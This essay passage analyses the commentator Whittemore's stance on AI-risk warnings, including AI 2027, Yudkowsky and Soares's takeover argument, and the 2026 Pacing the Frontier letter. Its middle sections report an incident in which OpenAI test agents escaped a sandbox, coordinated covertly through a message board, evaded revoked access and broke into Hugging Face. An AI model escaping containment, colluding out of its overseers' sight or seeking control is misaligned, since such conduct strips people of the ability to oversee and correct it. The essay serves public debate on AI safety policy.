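One signatory, the futurist Anders Sandberg, described himself in a comment that Whittemore read out as "somewhat of an optimist" about alignment and existential risk. He was increasingly worried that society might mishandle even "merely useful" AI and that its institutions might break down as a result. Someone can hold this view without thinking extinction warnings are foolish, and someone who rejects those warnings can still want urgent action.

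A humble claim, such as that AI may become much more powerful, can hardly turn out wrong, so it gives a government little to plan around. Acemoglu took a greater risk of being wrong when he told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI’s Economic Reckoning*, that 10 percent job displacement within a decade was likely, because people can check that prediction.

### AI 2027 and AI 2040

*AI 2027* is far more open to being proved wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025 as a dated story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In the story, AI agents are clumsy in mid-2025. By the end of that year OpenBrain is developing Agent-1, which is good at coding and at helping to train other models. During 2026 AI takes over more programming, China concentrates its resources on catching up, and AI visibly begins to take jobs. In early 2027 American officials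 see how well Agent-2 can hack, and China steals it. Later agents improve AI faster than people can follow, and superintelligence arrives around the end of the year. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and AI wipes out humanity, and another in which the developers slow down and keep control.

Whittemore retold much of this, and said that after the theft the scenario "spirals off into AI doomer fanfiction". He did not say which step he thought impossible. The part after the theft assumes that AI able to do AI research would speed up progress enormously, and that its makers would fail to give it the goals they intended. Someone who doubts the first assumption can point out that experiments still need time and computer chips, however clever the researcher is. Calling this part fan fiction shows where Whittemore stopped believing the scenario, but does not rebut either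 assumption.

In early 2026 the forecasters graded their own predictions for 2025. They found that progress on the measures they could quantify had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and they judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on track. At that rate, the events of late 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. However, 2025 was the tamest part of the scenario, and the chapters Whittemore mocked take place in 2027, so nobody has been able to grade them yet. The predicted job losses are harder to believe so far, since national unemployment figures up to the summer of 2026 showed no clear sign of them. Progress about a third slower than forecast makes the scenario's dates unreliable, but doesn't by itself show that its ending is false.

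Whittemore was less critical of the same group's *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026. The group called it a recommendation and "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the plan, the American and Chinese governments agree on a slowdown that each can verify without trusting the other, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Whittemore thought many of the old problems remained, but said that having a plan lets people talk more usefully about what to do if the concerns prove justified.

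That fits poorly with his dislike of ready-made prescriptions, because a ten-year slowdown agreed between two rival powers is highly prescriptive. That week he also responded warmly to Hassabis, who proposed a standards body for the most capable models, based on the industry organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Labs would voluntarily share models with it for testing up to 30 days before release. Whittemore seems to object to demands that come without a workable plan for meeting them. On that reading, the pause letter was a fair target, since its signatories wanted a halt within weeks and said little about how to enforce it.

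He also read out two harsh criticisms of Plan A. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found it so implausible that he did not know where to start, and said that people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence are very far apart from people like himself who don't. Ramez Naam of Singularity University argued that verification would give governments surveillance powers they would use for other purposes, all to stop "a made up threat". Naam's warning about surveillance has force even for someone who takes the threat seriously, since states rarely give up monitoring tools once they have them. But his conclusion depends on the threat being imaginary. If it has a real chance of coming true, the harms of surveillance have to be weighed against it.

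### Would other warnings have worked better?

Whittemore has also quoted the AI commentator Andrew Curran, who thinks safety advocates would have gained more by stressing social and economic harm than extinction. People already understand losing a job, and they don't need a theory of superintelligence to care about it. Carlini, in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, similarly urged people worried about doom to engage the public on serious risks it is willing to hear about. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) makes the case from within the field, citing a 21% fall in job posts for writing and coding after ChatGPT's release.

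This is a sensible tactic, and campaigners have partly adopted it. Most of the declaration's 33 principles concern matters such as children, monopolies and legal liability, and only a few deal with superintelligence. But the public may be more receptive to warnings about losing control than Curran supposes. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the most popular principle in the institute's poll was that humanity must remain in control of AI, with 83% agreeing. Protecting children from exploitation came second, at 77%. The result doesn't refute Curran, because extinction is a stranger and more specific idea than control, but it does suggest that jobs are not the only issue that can interest the public.

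People who believe a future AI system could kill everyone want rules about building it, but voters won over by warnings about unemployment may ask for retraining or a tax instead. It is also unclear whether Molly White was right that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, an essay from the effective altruism community, objected that critics mostly asserted this without evidence.

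### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Whether the extinction argument is sound is a separate matter from its timing, messengers or tone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the best-known version in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They begin with how companies make modern AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system's output scores well, rather than writing its rules one by one. Nobody can yet read those numbers well enough to tell what the system is aiming at.

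Many different aims can lead an AI to score well in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food. Humans ended up with a taste for sweetness, and then invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. An AI might likewise acquire aims that match its makers' wishes during training but diverge from them once it has more options.

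The next step in the argument is that almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. A superintelligence would therefore have reason to take control even if it bore people no ill will, and humanity would die as a side effect of whatever it was doing. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how it would win. They compare the contest to a novice playing chess against a far stronger player, where the novice can't predict the moves but can predict the result. They conclude that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and they want an international ban.

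In the July episode Whittemore gave the book one sentence, sarcastically listing it among "entirely grounded and realistic works" that the pause movement had inspired. The remark is a joke about how the book sounds. His complaint that warnings don't match existing technology doesn't answer the book either, because its title is a conditional about a machine that does not exist yet. Lee's remark about omnipotence, which Whittemore only read out, comes closer to an answer. If intelligence runs into hard limits, such as slow factories and experiments that take months, a cleverer opponent would not necessarily win. One could also dispute the book's claim about AI systems' aims by arguing that training gives them roughly the values their makers want and that researchers can correct the remaining errors.

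Whittemore's objection to certainty is valid here. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that everyone dies requires every step of their argument to be right, and reasonable people doubt several of them. But those doubts don't reduce the risk to zero. If, for illustration, a reader gives each of four steps a 50% chance of being right, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are right is about 6%. That is far below the certainty in the book's title, but still far more risk than anyone would accept for a new aircraft.

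### What he concedes

Whittemore has granted that many of AI's critics act in good faith and that nobody knows the future. That uncertainty counts against confident reassurance as much as against confident predictions of doom. In July he also accepted that most people don't rule out some kind of AI catastrophe, and said he objected to where the conversation starts.

He ended that episode more hopeful about the debate than he had expected to be. He said that since ChatGPT's launch it had moved at almost every turn towards more nuance, humility and interest in the facts. He now wanted to follow a forthcoming Vatican meeting on AI that would have made him cringe three years earlier. But his evidence was mostly a week of documents he liked, and the older style of warning continued. Two days later, Nobel laureates and other experts at a Vatican conference called for a treaty against the "reckless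 integration" of AI into nuclear weapons operations, Clarke (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

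## Should safeguards wait for observed failures? The test of 2026

In the notes for his episode of 27 August 2026, "How We Deal With Rogue AI", Whittemore extended his complaint about speculative warnings to policy, arguing that "effective safeguards must evolve from observed problems rather than imagined futures". He was responding to a security failure at OpenAI in July, when AI agents left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

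Whittemore had explained much of his thinking three weeks earlier, in The AI Daily Brief's *The Right Way to Worry About AI* (2026). He said anyone who watched AI knew it would keep getting more powerful, so the question was always whether people could handle that power. He thought most doomsday scenarios depended on dangerous capabilities arriving unnoticed, leaving no time to redesign technical systems and institutions. Instead, he saw researchers, journalists, policymakers and a growing number of ordinary people arguing about the problems as they appeared.

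Another argument for the principle is that engineers learn what went wrong by seeing a failure, and without that knowledge they may spend years guarding against the wrong thing. But somebody has to suffer the first failure, so the principle works best where first failures are small and people notice them quickly.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could hack. According to againstmoloch's *AI Radar #35*, it had removed the model's safeguards against offensive hacking for the test, which it ran in a sandbox, a closed environment with no internet access. In July the system escaped without anyone at OpenAI noticing and spent days inside Hugging Face's network. Whittemore first described a single agent, but later accounts, including Amanpour and Company's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), put the number in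 the hundreds.

Both companies published detailed reports, which Whittemore summarised in The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over two and a half days. Its staff struggled mostly with the volume, because thousands of failed attempts hid the few that worked. Nobody could reconstruct that many steps by hand, so the company used AI to help investigate. OpenAI said it had never intended to release the model involved.

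Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton of OpenAI described the earlier history at the Black Hat security conference in August. It began in early May, when agents faced security exercises they could not solve within the rules. Some left requests for help where other agents would find them. The requests grew into a message board where agents shared discoveries and divided up work. OpenAI revoked the access they were using and by early July believed it had contained the problem, but the agents found another way to leave messages. Wallace traced the behaviour to training, where pressure to work quickly can lead a model to look up an answer instead of doing the task.

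OpenAI then let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Fortune reported in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that they had six days at OpenAI's offices and could examine only the attack on Hugging Face, not the agents' earlier attempts to break out. That is a serious limit for anyone who wants to base safeguards on observed problems, since the earlier attempts would show how a small problem became a large one.

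### Whose case does it support?

Whittemore can point to fixes that followed a real incident. Sam Altman said OpenAI had paused training. At Black Hat, the company said it was deliberately slowing its research to improve security and greatly expanding its monitoring of agents. A regulator writing rules in 2023 might have anticipated a model escaping from a sandbox, but probably not agents leaving one another notes in a software store, which OpenAI's engineers now know to look for.

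Whittemore took the incident seriously. He allowed that weak guardrails or human mistakes might explain much of it, but said the agents' unplanned coordination changed how people should think about access to systems. He also thought OpenAI's detailed public account was "exactly what was supposed to happen".

His opponents can reply that people had predicted this kind of failure. In his 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio discussed loss of control over systems that act in the world without a human checking whether their actions are acceptable. In March 2026, about four months before the attack, the AI researcher David Krueger warned of rogue AI in a commentary for Fortune and called for a global shutdown of advanced AI development.

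The prediction came true only in part. The incident confirmed that capable agents may break rules to complete a task, and that their makers may not notice. It gave no sign that the agents sought power for its own sake, or that they could have resisted a determined effort to switch them off. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Amanpour and Company that the "gone rogue" headlines were the wrong story and a distraction from the real problem. One can describe the events without a rogue machine, as a company taking the safeguards off a hacking system and watching it too loosely. That description would support Whittemore's principle, because companies can correct carelessness after an accident.

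The weeks between May and July are harder for him to explain. OpenAI had seen a problem and applied a specific fix, much as he recommends, but the agents got round it and a worse failure followed. Fortune reported that critics asked why the company had not stopped the test and paused training once it found the message board. Whittemore read aloud a commentator who called OpenAI's first response "nonchalant" and doubted that this was its first encounter with agents colluding. OpenAI may have failed to learn the lesson, as a defender of the principle could argue, but then the principle depends on companies learning from small failures before a large one, when stopping still looks expensive and unnecessary.

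Some safeguards in this story also came before any failure. OpenAI used a sandbox because someone had imagined a hacking model reaching the internet. Whittemore's episode of 7 August includes a clearer example. Scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute had used an AI model called Evo to design new viruses that infect bacteria. They had excluded viruses that could harm people from Evo's training data, though no regulator had told them to. Waiting to observe an AI-designed human virus first would have been absurd, and Whittemore did not suggest it. He read out a comment that called this one group's decision the entire safety framework for the work and pointed out that the next laboratory had no obligation to copy it.

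Whittemore said he could guarantee that people would judge some uses of AI too risky. That allows for forbidding a use before it goes wrong. His principle is therefore easier to defend in a weaker form, in which observed failures should determine the details of a safeguard, but some safeguards can be adopted before any failure. Many of the people he criticises could accept that version.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

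On 28 July, while both companies were still explaining the attack, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Thinking Machines' chief scientist, John Schulman; Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon.

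They wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

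Unlike the 2023 pause letter, the statement did not ask anyone to stop. It set no date or capability threshold for a slowdown, and no limit on the pace of development. Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI, said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that failing to plan for one would be negligent. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought the statement was decent by 2024 standards but still too soft.

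Two weeks earlier Whittemore had said that petitions about AI risk lacked support inside the industry. The new letter had that support. Its signatories were building the most advanced systems, and Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly backed it. But a request for the means to slow down is much easier to sign than a demand to halt, so the letter doesn't show that the industry had come to agree with the earlier petitions. The industry wasn't unanimous either, as Samira Khan of Google DeepMind opposed both slowing down and involving the government.

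Most of Whittemore's assessment the next day was harsh. He understood "competitive pressure" to mean a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that slows down alone loses ground without making anyone safer. But he expected the public to hear that the companies did not want to stop making money while their rivals were still making it. As he had in April, he argued that people would accept the risks only for much larger benefits.

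Whittemore also asked why Altman and Amodei had not written a joint statement with first thoughts on when pacing would be needed and a date for further talks. The question is fair, given how much power they have over the matter. Altman gave part of the answer in a remark that Whittemore read out in the same episode. He said OpenAI was looking for a way to pace development that would not look like collusion among the labs or like regulatory capture, where companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, was already accusing the two leading labs of something close to regulatory capture.

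Whittemore was most frustrated by the signatories' faith in Washington. He described American AI policy as depending on a few officials and the president's mood, and warned, "Once power is handed to the government, it does not come back." He conceded that the risk might be worth taking, since perhaps only a government could arrange international coordination. He thought the signatories really needed the government to deal with China, and should have said so. The prospects for coordination with China were poor, as its Commerce Ministry had accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" the day before the letter appeared.

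He then changed direction, explaining Ball's position by imagining a boat trip with a 50% chance of a storm. People would prepare, he reasoned, even though the forecast was uncertain. The comparison is a good one, but it is hard to reconcile with what he argued a month later, because the storm they prepare for has not happened yet. He could answer that forecasters have observed thousands of storms, while nobody has observed a superintelligence. That is a reason to trust AI forecasts less, but even a low-confidence forecast of a very bad storm can justify carrying life jackets.

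### Would there be a second try?

The main objection to learning from failures comes from effective altruists, who worry about an error that nobody would survive. Safeguards against an AI system able to take control and keep it would have to be in place before it did so, and people could design them only by reasoning about an event they had never seen.

On 7 August Whittemore read his listeners a version of this from an OpenAI employee who posts as roon. Roon wrote that the damage so far was entirely acceptable given AI's benefits, and that the cybercrime of the next few years would be too. He feared that these systems might behave like self-replicating life forms, and that the harm they could do would grow without limit as their intelligence grew. He thought the problems could be solved, but wasn't sure that civilisation would be careful enough in time. He also thought a pause by one company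 or country would be useless, because the developers most willing to stop are the ones most concerned with safety.

Whittemore thought warnings would come before a fatal failure. In July he said one of his biggest problems with the discourse about existential risk was its picture of a world that wakes up one day to find it has lost control. He thought this denied people's ability to work things out along the way. He argued that there would always be alarming moments that made more people pay attention, and he counted several in 2026, including Washington's reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model. He "begrudgingly" welcomed the letter he had just criticised because its existence, and the furious argument about it, showed him that people were not sleepwalking.

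The evidence for early warnings is good so far. PBS News Hour's *AI agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (2026) reported similar events at Anthropic and Meta, so more than one company had a warning well short of catastrophe. It's less certain that warnings will stay visible. OpenAI's agents cooperated for some time before anyone understood what they were doing, and Whittemore's own headlines on 2 September included growing concern about models whose reasoning people cannot follow. A more capable system might give fewer signs of trouble, or none that its makers could recognise.

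People also have to respond fast enough. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #78* argues that making computer security strong enough to contain AI reliably will probably take years, while capabilities are advancing much faster. It adds that more escapes may follow unless someone deliberately slows development. Automated AI research would shorten the time between a small failure and a large one. Whittemore's answer depends on that interval staying long, but he gave no estimate of it. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted tools to lengthen it.

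He supported his optimism with a comparison to finance, where he thinks constant talk of an AI bubble makes a disastrous one less likely. Investors who fear a bubble can sell, which lowers the price, but employees who fear losing control of AI can sign a letter and go back to work without slowing development. Whittemore had made nearly the same point against the signatories when he told them that "saying we should take action is not the same as taking action".

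Public argument did produce some action. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Lieu cited the Hugging Face incident as a reason in a statement quoted by thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*. A bill written after an observed failure seems to fit Whittemore's principle, but on 7 August he warned against hasty, technically unsophisticated legislation and against victory laps by the AI safety movement. He wanted a slower and messier process involving everyone, and agreed that the incidents would have been useful only if people put real resources into solutions. That process will seem too slow to someone who expects a dangerous leap within a year or two, though someone who expects decades of gradual change can reasonably prefer it.

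### His coverage in the autumn

Whittemore kept to observed problems over the following months. In the notes for "The Real Risks of AI Agents" on 28 September, he wrote that agents can cause serious disruption without posing an existential threat, and discussed recent security incidents at OpenAI and the limits of restricting what agents may do. On 22 October he covered attackers and defenders using AI to fight over the internet's weak points "at superhuman speed". At that pace, defenders may have little time to learn from one attack before the next.

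The day before the episode on agents, Whittemore had discussed "The Rise of the AI Moderates", about people who reject a choice between unchecked optimism and inevitable doom. He included the views of the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and of AI researchers. In August he had called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the mirror image of the view that AI must accelerate at all costs because someone else will build it anyway, and said the real world lay between the two. In the same episode he described himself as about as strong an AI advocate as possible, so he was placing an enthusiast's view near the centre.

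Of about fifty episodes of his programme listed between 24 September and 19 November, perhaps half a dozen had titles about risk or regulation, a much smaller share than in the autumn of 2023. The rest dealt mostly with new models, business use and Anthropic's flotation. Titles are a crude measure, and he often covers safety in the headlines at the start of a show. Still, he gave the subject no more prominence after real incidents than he had when the dangers were largely hypothetical.

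On 11 October he returned to the question of who should act on the warnings, spending about three minutes of The AI Daily Brief's *The 5 Debates Shaping AI* (2026) on whether the industry should regulate itself or government should oversee it. Neither option had looked promising that summer. He had called trust in Washington naive, and on 28 August he reported in his headlines that a proposed self-regulatory body for AI had stalled. Safeguards that develop from observed failures need somebody with the authority to investigate the failures and make every lab adopt the fixes, including labs that have not had an accident.
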